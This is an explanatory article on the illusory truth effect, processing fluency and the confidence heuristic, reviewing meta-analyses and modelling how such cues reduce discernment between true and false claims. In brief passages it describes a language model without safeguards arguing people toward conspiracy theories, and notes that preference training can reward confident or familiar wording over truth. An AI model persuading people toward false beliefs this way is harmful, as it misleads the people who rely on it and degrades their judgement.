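# How repetition, ease of reading and expressed confidence persuade regardless of truth

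## What a truth advantage is and how a cue can weaken it

People rarely check a claim from scratch. They judge much of what they hear by whether they have met the claim before, how easy it is to take in, and how sure the speaker sounds. False claims can also be familiar, easy to take in and confidently stated. Psychologists have run experiments on repetition since 1977, and have also studied ease of reading and expressed confidence. The findings are relevant to the common assumption that people get closer to the truth by thinking a matter over, reading about it or discussing it.

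Suppose a woman hears that a dishwasher uses less water than washing up by hand, and doubts it. Two weeks later somebody asks her about it, and after thinking again she believes it. She may have read a test that compared the two, or she may only have heard the claim twice more, seen it in one short, clear sentence, or heard it from a brother-in-law who sounded certain. In each case she would probably say she had reconsidered, and an onlooker who sees only her two answers cannot tell what changed her mind. The useful test is whether she would have come to believe the claim just as readily if it had been false.

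The answer matters to anyone who gives a considered judgement more weight than a first one, as courts do when they send a jury out to deliberate. It also matters to AI companies that use preference training, which means training a language model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer an answer because it is familiar, easy to read or confidently worded, the training strengthens those qualities in the model's answers. Giving raters more time helps only to the extent that it leads them to prefer the true answer.

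### Truth advantage

The truth advantage of a procedure, such as reading, discussion or a minute of reflection, is the extent to which it moves people more towards true claims than towards false ones. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, measured the truth advantage of reflection. Participants had seven seconds to judge whether a headline from social media accurately described a real event, while holding a pattern of five dots in memory, which left little attention for thinking. They then saw the headline again and answered without the time limit or the memory task. After this second look, they believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before.

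The second answers did not split further along party lines, as they should have if people reason mainly to defend beliefs that suit their politics, which some psychologists hold. But the participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and gave false headlines little credence to begin with, so the result may not apply to people who readily believe them.

Conversations with a persuasive AI system can lack a truth advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first of four experiments, which had 1,092 participants and used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the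 model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these shifts could be due to chance, so on average the conversations moved people's beliefs away from the truth about as much as towards it.

A procedure can have no truth advantage in its average effect and still have one in its largest effects. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

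### Discernment and response bias

Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. It measures people's beliefs at a given time, whereas a truth advantage measures how a procedure changed those beliefs. The two are equal for people who start out undecided about every claim.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 measurements of discernment from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the mean rating, not weighted for sample size, was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, a gap of 0.24.

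A standardised effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, which lets researchers compare studies that used different rating scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect size for discernment was d = 1.12, and 298 of the 303 estimates were above zero. People can tell true headlines from false ones much better than those who worry about fake news usually assume, so a misleading cue has plenty of room to reduce discernment.

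High belief in false claims can arise even when discernment is good, because a person may simply say "true" to nearly everything. Response bias is a general readiness to call claims true, whatever their actual truth. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, borrow two formulas from research on perception that keep this readiness apart from discernment. Let H be the share of true items that a person calls true, and FA the share of false items that the same person calls true. The function z turns a share into a distance from 50%, in standard deviations of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

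d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Here d′ measures discernment and c measures response bias. c is zero when a person has no bias and negative when they lean towards answering "true". Someone who calls 99% of the true items and 99% of the false items true has a d′ of zero and a c of −2.33.

Political agreement affects how much people believe headlines but has little effect on how well they tell true ones from false ones (discernment). Pfänder and Altay found that people were much less sceptical of headlines that suited their politics than of uncongenial ones, whether true or false (d = 0.78). Discernment was only 0.08 higher for the uncongenial headlines, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, had concluded from an earlier review that people discern better among congenial headlines. Pfänder and Altay's pooled estimate points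 slightly the other way, and its interval almost rules out such an advantage. Both works agree that people believe congenial news more.

Response bias can also shift towards scepticism, which can be mistaken for an improvement. Bad News is an online game meant to train players to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in which, in all but two cases, the game made players more likely to answer "false" without making them better at telling true from false. In one experiment with 198 people, the game had an effect of d = 0.47 on response bias but only d = 0.09 on discernment, which could be due to chance. The game would have looked successful if only belief in the false headlines had been measured. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports survey experiments in the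 United States, Poland and Hong Kong that found signs that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can all make people more suspicious of both true and false information.

### Cues that work on truths and falsehoods alike

A truth-insensitive cue is a feature that raises belief in a claim by about the same amount whether the claim is true or false. A cue can have this effect even if it appears more often with true claims than with false ones.

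Repetition fits the definition fairly well. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. In a typical experiment, people first encounter some statements (the exposure phase) and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones (the test phase). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.37. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove the two effects are equal, but if repetition favours either kind of statement, it seems to favour true ones slightly.

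The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is processing fluency, the felt ease of perceiving, reading or understanding something. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If this is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to take in should also make it seem truer, even without repetition.

Expressed confidence works through a different habit, the confidence heuristic, which is to assume that a person who sounds sure probably knows. How reliable this assumption is depends on the speaker's calibration, meaning how closely how sure they sound matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster claims to be 90% sure, the forecast comes true about nine times in ten.

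People do use calibration when they can see it. *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that compared a source who was sure of everything with one who was sure of some things and hesitant about others. People usually preferred the first source, but their preference reversed after both turned out to be wrong about something, the first on a point it had stated confidently and the second on a point where it had hesitated. Listeners can't make this correction until they have seen such errors, and they have seen none when the source is a stranger or the topic is one they can't check.

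In conversations with AI systems, claim density also matters. This is the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model made about a dozen concrete, checkable claims per conversation that were relevant to the participant's theory. Few people could verify that many claims while typing a reply, so the claims can impress them whether or not they are true.

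### An additive model

How much damage a truth-insensitive cue does depends on which claims carry it, and a small model is enough to see why. It measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person gives to the claim. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%; positive numbers mean more belief than that and negative numbers less. The scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on it, under the standard rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' rule). The whole model is one line:

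belief in log-odds = evidence + cue

Suppose a person's knowledge of a topic adds +0.5 for a true claim and −0.5 for a false one. With no cue, she rates the true claim at 62% and the false claim at 38%, which happen to be close to the average ratings of true and false news above. If both claims carry a cue worth +0.6, the true claim rises to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, or 75%, and the false one to −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, or 53%.

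| Which claims carry the cue | Belief in the true claim | Belief in the false claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Both | 75% | 53% | 22 points |
| Only the false claim | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Only the true claim | 75% | 38% | 37 points |

A cue barely changes the gap in belief between true and false claims if it appears on both, but removes most of the gap if it appears only on the false claim. The signal detection formulas give the same pattern if the percentages stand for the share of people who answer "true". d′ is about 0.6 with no cue or with the cue on both claims, and a little over 0.2 with the cue on the false claim only. Most real situations fall in between. If 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones carry the cue, average belief is about 65% for the true claims and 50% for the false, a gap of 15 points.

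A truth-insensitive cue harms discernment mainly when falsehoods carry it more often than truths do, but it raises belief in falsehoods either way. In the table, the cue raises belief in the false claim from 38% to 53%, whether or not the true claim also has it. Someone who acts on whatever she thinks more likely than not will now act on a falsehood she would have left alone. Lower discernment and higher belief in falsehoods harm different people. Someone deciding whether to act on a single claim is harmed by the higher belief even if her discernment is intact. A rater picking the better of two answers can be misled only by an uneven cue, because a cue that both answers carry cancels out. If only the false answer carries it, a cue worth more than 1.0 ranks that answer above the true one.

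Under Bayes' rule, a weight of +0.6 is right for a cue that appears about 1.8 times as often on true claims as on false ones. Familiarity may well be such a cue in some settings, but it can mislead people who keep giving it the same weight after the setting changes.

The numbers are illustrative, and a cue of +0.6 is rather large against an evidence gap of 1.0. The published averages are 0.37 for repetition and 1.12 for discernment, but the comparison is rough because most of the repetition studies used trivia and the discernment studies used news. Experimenters often choose trivia because participants are unlikely to know the answer. With such trivia, the evidence term is close to zero, and even a modest cue can decide the judgement.

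The model also understates the effect of a very strong cue. When the cue adds 3 to the log-odds of both claims, belief is 97% for one and 92% for the other, so the gap in percentage points nearly closes while the gap in log-odds stays the same. In the model, the cue adds the same amount however strong the evidence is, which may not be true for claims that a person knows to be false.

In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, reflection during a second look widened the gap between true and false political headlines by 0.36 in log-odds. A cue that added 0.6 to the false headlines only would more than cancel that gain, while the same cue on all the headlines would leave it intact. Experimenters create the second situation when they repeat true and false statements equally often, but outside the laboratory, the people who want a claim believed decide how often to repeat it.

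## Repeated trivia and headlines

The first experiment on repetition and belief used statements that sounded plausible but few people could check from memory. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked participants how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two examples: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent. Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, and only some of the statements were repeated across sessions.

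Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the unrepeated ones did not change. If people had grown more trusting over the sessions, their ratings of the unrepeated statements would have risen too. They also can't have looked up many of the answers between sessions, because that would have lowered their ratings of the false statements.

It was a fairly hard test of the idea, because participants judged the truth of each statement the first time they saw it, and later studies suggest that doing so weakens the effect of repetition.

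### The standard experiment

Most later experiments compress this into an exposure phase, with no truth ratings, and a test phase. In a careful version described in *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) collected 240 trivia statements from earlier studies and had 77 people in Britain rate them from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale. One true statement names the area between the eyebrows (the glabella), and one false statement gives the length of a galactic year as 2,500 Earth years.

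In the exposure phase, a new group of participants sorted 64 of the statements into topics such as geography or sport. The sorting made sure they read each statement without wondering whether it was true. In the test phase, they rated 16 statements from the sorting task and 16 new ones, and half of each set were true. Statements that were repeated for some participants were new to others, so the repeated ones could not get higher ratings just by being more plausible. When the test followed immediately, the average rating was 4.80 for repeated statements and 4.12 for new ones.

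This design measures how much repetition affects belief when people have almost nothing else to judge by. That makes the effect easy to detect, but it also means we can infer little from the result about claims people know something about.

Researchers can measure the effect by comparing repeated statements with new ones in the same test, as Henderson, Simons and Barr did, or by comparing each statement's rating with the one the same person gave it earlier. The second method requires people to rate a statement's truth when they first encounter it, and it tends to give smaller effects.

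### The size of the effect

Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of the effect in 2010, pooling 51 studies. They estimated its size at d = 0.39 when repeated statements were compared with their own earlier ratings, and at about 0.50 when they were compared with new statements. The second figure became the standard one to quote. But Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, point out that 23 of the 51 studies gave no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues had to take them from other studies. This can easily make a standardised effect size too large or too small. Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis, but concluded that the older papers left out too much information for a valid one, and catalogued the research instead.

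Ye and colleagues nevertheless pooled 366 effect sizes from 31,184 participants in studies dating from 1977 to 2025. They compared new statements only with statements that participants had encountered once before. They too had to fill in missing data, estimating standard deviations for 136 of the effects and, for 282, the correlation between a person's ratings of repeated and new statements. To check how much these estimates mattered, they filled the gaps with the lowest and then the highest values seen in other studies. The overall effect was 0.44 with the lowest values and 0.35 with the highest, close to their main estimate of 0.37.

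That estimate includes a correction for a worrying pattern, which is that the smaller studies reported larger effects. The likeliest reason is that small studies with weak results tend to stay unpublished. The correction fits a line through all the results:

observed effect = g₀ + b × (standard error)² + remaining variation

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so g₀ is the effect that an extremely large study should find. It was 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Ye and colleagues added this correction after a statistical reviewer objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that the first version's estimates were probably inflated without it. They caution that the method becomes less accurate when effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here.

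*An overview of TED*, the online summary of the Truth Effect Database, gives a much larger figure, an average effect of 0.70. The database collects individual judgements from 56 studies with open data. According to the summary, this sample is biased because it leaves out every study without open data. The summary does not correct for small studies. It also uses each participant's average rating, and averages vary less than single ratings, so the same difference in points can look larger.

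Percentages avoid this problem. In the database's experiments with true-or-false answers, the fitted model implies that a typical participant calls about 50% of new statements true and about 65% of repeated ones. That is a rise of 0.58 in log-odds (interval 0.41 to 0.75), so the cue of +0.6 in the additive model above is realistic for one repetition of an obscure trivia statement.

The effect varies a great deal from one experiment to another. In Ye and colleagues' main model, the variance of the underlying effects is 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, roughly one comparison in five would show no effect or a reversed one. Some of the variation comes from known differences in design, such as whether statements are marked as false at the first exposure.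 The design features that Ye and colleagues recorded account for about 37% of the variance between studies.

Most people show the effect, at least with trivia. In an experiment by Henderson, Simons and Barr, 483 of the 567 participants (85%) rated repeated statements as truer, on average, than new ones. If repetition had no effect, about half would have done so by chance.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Ye and colleagues cite a count in which 96% of the studies reported a statistically significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with effects this variable unless researchers leave many weak results unpublished. They also had some concerns about bias in 139 of their 182 studies, mainly because most researchers had not registered their plans in advance and so could have chosen the most flattering analysis afterwards. However, these studies did not report reliably larger effects than the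 43 at low risk of bias. With five exceptions, the research comes from Europe and North America, so little is known about whether repetition works as well on people elsewhere.

### Headlines and other kinds of claim

Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for "standard statements", a category that covers any plain declarative sentence, much of it trivia. For headlines laid out as social media posts, the effect was only 0.17, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and the figure for headlines comes from 43 effects, compared with 309 for standard statements. Opinions and marketing claims had an effect of 0.47, from only 12 comparisons.

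Ye and colleagues offer two possible reasons why repetition has a weaker effect on headlines than on trivia. Fake news researchers often use headlines without selecting the ones that readers are unsure about, so participants can judge them on more than repetition. The look of a social media post may also make people more wary. Pfänder and Altay provide some support for this second reason, since participants in their studies leaned further towards disbelief when a headline came with a picture than when it was plain text. The first reason is more worrying because, if it is right, repetition could have as large an effect on headlines that readers are unsure about as it has on trivia.

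The effect was 0.46 for true statements (interval 0.36 to 0.56) and 0.33 for false ones (0.23 to 0.42), and the intervals overlap. It was 0.31 for statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions and meaningless sentences. The share of true statements in an experiment made no detectable difference to the effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that people trust repetition less when most of what they read is false.

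Repetition can make a claim more persuasive even when the wording changes. The effect was at least as large for paraphrased statements as for those repeated word for word (0.63 against 0.36), although only 16 comparisons used paraphrases and the difference could be due to chance. Spoken and written statements gave similar results. So campaigners can probably benefit from repetition while varying the wording and the medium, which also makes the repetition harder to notice.

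### More repetitions

Outside the laboratory, people may see the same claim dozens of times. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of such repetition using only true trivia statements, so that participants would not learn anything false. In the first session, participants saw each statement for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting it was. They saw some statements once and others up to 9 times in the first experiment, or up to 27 times in the second. A week later, they rated how true the old statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

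| Times seen in the first session | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber describe the rise as logarithmic, meaning that each repetition adds less than the one before. A logarithmic curve fit the ratings better than a straight line, but it seems to understate the effect of the first exposure. On any logarithmic curve, the first of 27 exposures would produce about a fifth of the total gain. In the second experiment, it produced half (0.62 of 1.23 points). After the ninth exposure, there was no statistically reliable gain.

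The experiments were small, with 51 and 57 participants in the final analysis. Many people dropped out, understandably, since the first session of the second experiment took over an hour and consisted of 443 near-identical trials. Hassan and Barber expect repetitions to have a larger effect when they are spaced out than when they are close together, and they mention preliminary results from their laboratory that support this. They could not check it in these two experiments because they had not recorded the random order in which each participant saw the statements.

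Repetition can also backfire when people notice why somebody is doing it. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. More repetition appeared to make the claim more believable by itself, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which offset much of the gain. A trivia experiment has no speaker with an interest in the answer, so its results may overstate what one person can achieve by repeating a claim. This is less of a concern when the repetitions seem to come from different people.

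### Longer delays

Henderson, Simons and Barr tested how long the effect lasts. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data, so the result could not affect whether it was published. The same participants took four tests over a month, each combining different statements from the original sorting task with statements they had not seen before.

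| Time since the first exposure | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was statistically significant at every delay, but over 40% of it had gone after a day and about 80% after a month.

The meta-analyses, however, did not find that the effect fades steadily. Dechêne and colleagues found nearly the same effect whether the test came on the same day, within a week or later. Ye and colleagues found a smaller average effect after more than a week (0.25) than in immediate tests (0.46), but no steady decline in between. After they adjusted for other differences in design, the only reliable difference was that tests later on the same day gave smaller effects than tests a few days later, the opposite of fading.

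An experiment that follows the same people is better evidence on this point than a comparison between studies, because studies with long delays differ from studies with short ones in many other ways. But this is a single experiment, and two earlier ones that compared a few minutes with a week had different results. One found a smaller effect after a week, and the other found an effect only after a week. Hassan and Barber's participants also rated statements they had seen once about half a point higher than new ones after a week. That is more than the 0.27 points Henderson, Simons and Barr found, even though Hassan and Barber used a shorter scale.

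The effect of a single exposure probably fades, at a rate that depends on the circumstances, so anyone who wants a claim to stay believable has to keep repeating it. In the 1977 experiment, the repeated statements appeared every two weeks, and their ratings kept going up.

### The cost to discernment

How much does all this weaken people's ability to tell true claims from false ones? For news, a rough answer comes from setting the effect of repetition against the discernment that Pfänder and Altay measured, d = 1.12. If ratings of true and false headlines both follow bell curves of the same width, this figure translates into the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one:

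P = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent ratings varies more than either rating does. With d = 1.12, the true headline gets the higher rating in 79% of pairs.

If readers have already seen the false headlines once but have never seen the true ones, repetition raises the false headlines' ratings by 0.17. The gap then shrinks to 0.95, and the true headline is rated higher in 75% of pairs.

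| Which headlines readers have seen before | Gap (d) | Pairs in which the true headline gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all of them | 1.12 | 79% |
| Only the false ones | 0.95 | 75% |
| Only the false ones, with the effect at the top of its interval (0.34) | 0.78 | 71% |
| Only the true ones | 1.29 | 82% |

This is rough arithmetic across studies that used different scales and different people. The main problem is that the two meta-analyses may not divide by the same kind of standard deviation, since some studies report it for single ratings and others for participants' averages. A second calculation avoids standard deviations. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1, repetition adds about 0.08 in the Truth Effect Database. If the effect on headlines is the same fraction of this as in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues (0.17/0.41), repetition adds about 0.033 to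 their ratings. The average gap between true and false news on such a scale is 0.24, so repeating only the false headlines would close about 14% of it. The first calculation gives 15%. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the unit of measurement doesn't distort the answer badly.

On this estimate, a single repetition does limited harm to people's judgement of news, even in the worst case, where only falsehoods benefit. Several repetitions would do more, and if headlines behave like trivia in this respect, many would roughly double the effect, bringing the result close to the 71% in the table. Delay reduces the effect. Most of the news people see is true, as Pfänder and Altay note, so familiarity may often favour the truth.

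The estimate may also be too optimistic, because it starts from a high level of discernment. Most of the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which may favour claims that are clearly false. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had people and fact-checkers judge them soon afterwards. Discernment was lower in these studies, and participants erred towards believing false news instead of doubting true news. If discernment starts lower, the same repetition effect removes a larger share of it.

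As in the additive model, repetition raises belief in a false headline even when it raises belief in true ones just as much. If 30% of readers would believe a false headline the first time they saw it, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations raises that to about 36%, or a fifth more believers.

Repetition impairs people's judgment much more when they know next to nothing about the claims, as with the trivia in most of these experiments. When Henderson, Simons and Barr reanalysed an earlier experiment with statements chosen for their uncertainty, they detected no difference between ratings of the true and false ones. If there is no gap before repetition, an effect of 0.41 means that people will rate a repeated falsehood as truer than a new truth in about 61% of pairs, or 59% with the average effect for false statements (0.33). The percentages from the Truth Effect Database lead to the same conclusion.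 If people call 65% of repeated falsehoods true but only 50% of new truths, d′ is about −0.4, which is worse than guessing.

A modest amount of knowledge would be enough to reverse this. On these figures, people would believe a repeated falsehood more than a new truth only if their knowledge led them to rate new truths less than about 0.4 standard deviations above new falsehoods. For news, the average gap is almost three times as large. The calculation assumes that repetition adds as much belief to claims people know something about as to claims they know nothing about, and the smaller effect for headlines is one reason to doubt that.

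## Repeating claims that people know to be false

For decades, most psychologists in the field assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer. On that view, nobody who knows that the Pacific is larger would come to believe "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" by reading it a second time. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*.

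They ran the standard experiment with some statements that participants probably knew about and some they probably didn't, and sorted the statements in two ways. The first used norms from an earlier sample, and a falsehood could count as "known" if 60% of that sample had answered correctly. The second used a knowledge check at the end of the experiment, in which each participant saw the true and false versions of a statement and picked the correct one.

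Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in both known and unknown statements, however they sorted statements into the two groups. People who could name the cyclops as the one-eyed giant of Greek myth still tended to rate "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology" as more true after reading it twice. The researchers call this knowledge neglect, meaning that people have the relevant knowledge in memory but fail to use it.

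The knowledge check was flawed because it came after the repetition. If reading about the Minotaur twice persuaded someone, she might fail the check, and the analysis would treat her as never having known the answer. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, measured knowledge before the experiment began and found the effect again. So did *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, with 668 participants and claims that most people recognise as false.

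### Knowledge first or fluency first

Repetition could make known falsehoods more believable in two ways. People may search their memory first and rely on fluency, the ease of processing a statement, only when they recall nothing relevant. Or they may rely on fluency first, judging a statement true because it feels easy, before they search their memory.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues wrote each possibility as a probability tree. K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that she relies on fluency when she gets to that step, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has neither to go on. For a false statement, the knowledge-first tree is:

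- She retrieves the knowledge (K) and answers "false".
- She does not retrieve it (1 − K).
  - She relies on fluency (F) and answers "true".
  - She does not (1 − F), and guesses "true" with probability G.

The fluency-first tree has the same steps in a different order:

- She relies on fluency (F) and answers "true".
- She does not (1 − F).
  - She retrieves the knowledge (K) and answers "false".
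  - She does not retrieve it (1 − K), and guesses "true" with probability G.

Multiplying along the branches gives the probability that she calls the falsehood true:

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a person retrieves the relevant knowledge 70% of the time (K), relies on the fluency of a repeated statement 30% of the time (F), and otherwise guesses true or false with equal probability. If she consults her knowledge first, she calls the repeated falsehood true 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5% of the time. If she relies on fluency first, she calls it true 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 40.5% of the time. The difference of 21 percentage points is exactly K × F, the share of occasions on which she has both the knowledge and the feeling of ease, and the order determines which one she uses.

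If she relies on fluency only 10% of the time for a new statement, the two trees give these percentages of "true" answers:

| | Knowledge first, new | Knowledge first, repeated | Fluency first, new | Fluency first, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 86.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| False statement | 16.5% | 19.5% | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| Gap | 70 points | 70 points | 63 points | 49 points |

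If people use knowledge first, the gap equals K, so repetition doesn't reduce discernment as long as it falls on true and false statements equally. If they use fluency first, the gap is K × (1 − F), and repeating every statement shrinks it from 63 points to 49. That is a larger loss than in the additive model, where a cue that appears on every claim reduces the gap only slightly.

The two trees give identical figures for true statements because, in both, a person rejects a true statement only if she fails to retrieve the knowledge, doesn't rely on fluency and then guesses wrong. The order of the first two steps doesn't affect the result. Only false statements can therefore show which tree is right, and only if people know the relevant facts well enough for K × F to be large.

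Fazio, Brashier and colleagues fitted both tree models to the answers from their second experiment, and the fluency-first model fitted better. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge.

### The case for knowledge first

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first tree. One problem was that the data could not determine the tree's values for fluency (F) and guessing (G). These two steps are adjacent and lead to the same answers, so many combinations of F and G fit equally well, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Shechter and Klauer merged F and G into a single value and added a separate boost for repeated statements.

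The more important problem was that the original trees used the same K for true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer think people find it harder to use what they know against a falsehood. The true statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day closely matches what a reader has stored in memory, so it brings that fact to mind. The false statement that they sleep at night matches it less well, and a reader who does recall the fact must still notice the contradiction. The revised tree therefore allows a lower K for false statements.

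Shechter and Klauer refitted the models to seven existing data sets from six papers, including both experiments from 2015. The revised knowledge-first tree did about as well overall as the fluency-first one. One data set, from a study of children, clearly favoured fluency first and another clearly favoured knowledge first. The older results can't settle which comes first, so they ran two new experiments, with 324 participants in total, to try to find out.

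The first experiment had 198 participants and added implausible falsehoods, which almost anyone would reject. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. The knowledge-first tree fitted the answers well, but the fluency-first tree fitted them badly, even after Shechter and Klauer allowed repetition to add less fluency to the implausible falsehoods.

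The second experiment, with 126 students in Germany, varied how easily participants could recall what they knew. Before judging whether a helicopter is "an airplane without an engine", some read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not, and others read an irrelevant fact. The helpful facts nearly doubled the effect size for telling true statements from false ones, from d = 2.21 to 4.13, but didn't detectably change the effect of repetition. If people consult their knowledge before relying on fluency, making that knowledge easier to recall should have reduced the effect of repetition.

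The knowledge-first tree again fitted better than the fluency-first tree, but this time it too failed the statistical test of fit (p = 0.001). Repetition affected true statements (d = 0.50) much more than false ones (0.14, which could be due to chance), whereas both trees predict the reverse. As Shechter and Klauer acknowledge, the fluency-first tree did worse partly because it makes this wrong prediction more strongly. The second experiment therefore only weakly supports the knowledge-first tree, and most of the evidence for it comes from the implausible falsehoods in the first experiment.

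They suggest that the conflict with the 2015 result arose because participants in the earlier study knew less than it appeared. Under the 60% criterion, as many as two people in five might not have known that a "known" falsehood was false. The individual check was also easier than the real task, because it showed the true version next to the false one, while participants judging truth saw one statement alone. If K was low for the false statements, the two trees would have made similar predictions, and it would have been hard to tell from the data which was right. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it by running both sorts of material in the same experiment.

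### Very implausible statements

The effect of fluency has limits, though researchers disagree about where they are. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that earlier exposure to statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square" did not change how accurate people judged them to be. They concluded that a claim needs only a little plausibility for repetition to make it more believable.

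A year later, two of them, Rand and Pennycook, reached a different conclusion with Lisa Fazio in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019). They suggest that repetition raises every statement by the same amount on an underlying scale of plausibility, and that people answer "true" if the statement lands above a threshold. Repetition therefore changes many answers when a statement starts close to the threshold, but hardly any when it starts far away. They tested 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious and found that repetition had the largest effect on those that about half of people called true, as this account predicts.

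Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, show that this was a weak test. A rival account, in which the push itself is largest for statements of middling plausibility, predicts nearly the same pattern. In their simulations, the 2019 method would have ruled out the rival only about 12% of the time if the effect was small. When they compared the two accounts directly, the constant push predicted the 2019 data 56 times better. That advantage nearly vanished, and in one case reversed, under different assumptions about the likely size of the push. A second data set, from an independent group, favoured the constant push by more than 100 to 1 under every assumption they tried.

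The constant push is easy to write with the z function from the signal detection formulas. If N is the share of people who call a statement true when it is new and R the share when it is repeated, then:

z(R) = z(N) + s

Aktepe and Heck's estimates imply that s is about 0.14 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the other data set. For a typical participant, that works out as follows:

| "True" answers when new | When repeated (s = 0.14) | When repeated (s = 0.32) |
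|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% |
| 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Repetition may raise belief that the Earth is a perfect square only from 1% to 1.4%, a change that an experiment of ordinary size would easily miss. Lacassagne, Bena and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, looked for such an effect by showing absurd statements five times instead of once and using a 100-point rating scale. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, but all the ratings stayed on the "false" side of the midpoint. About half of the participants showed no effect or a reversed one, a much larger share than with ordinary trivia.

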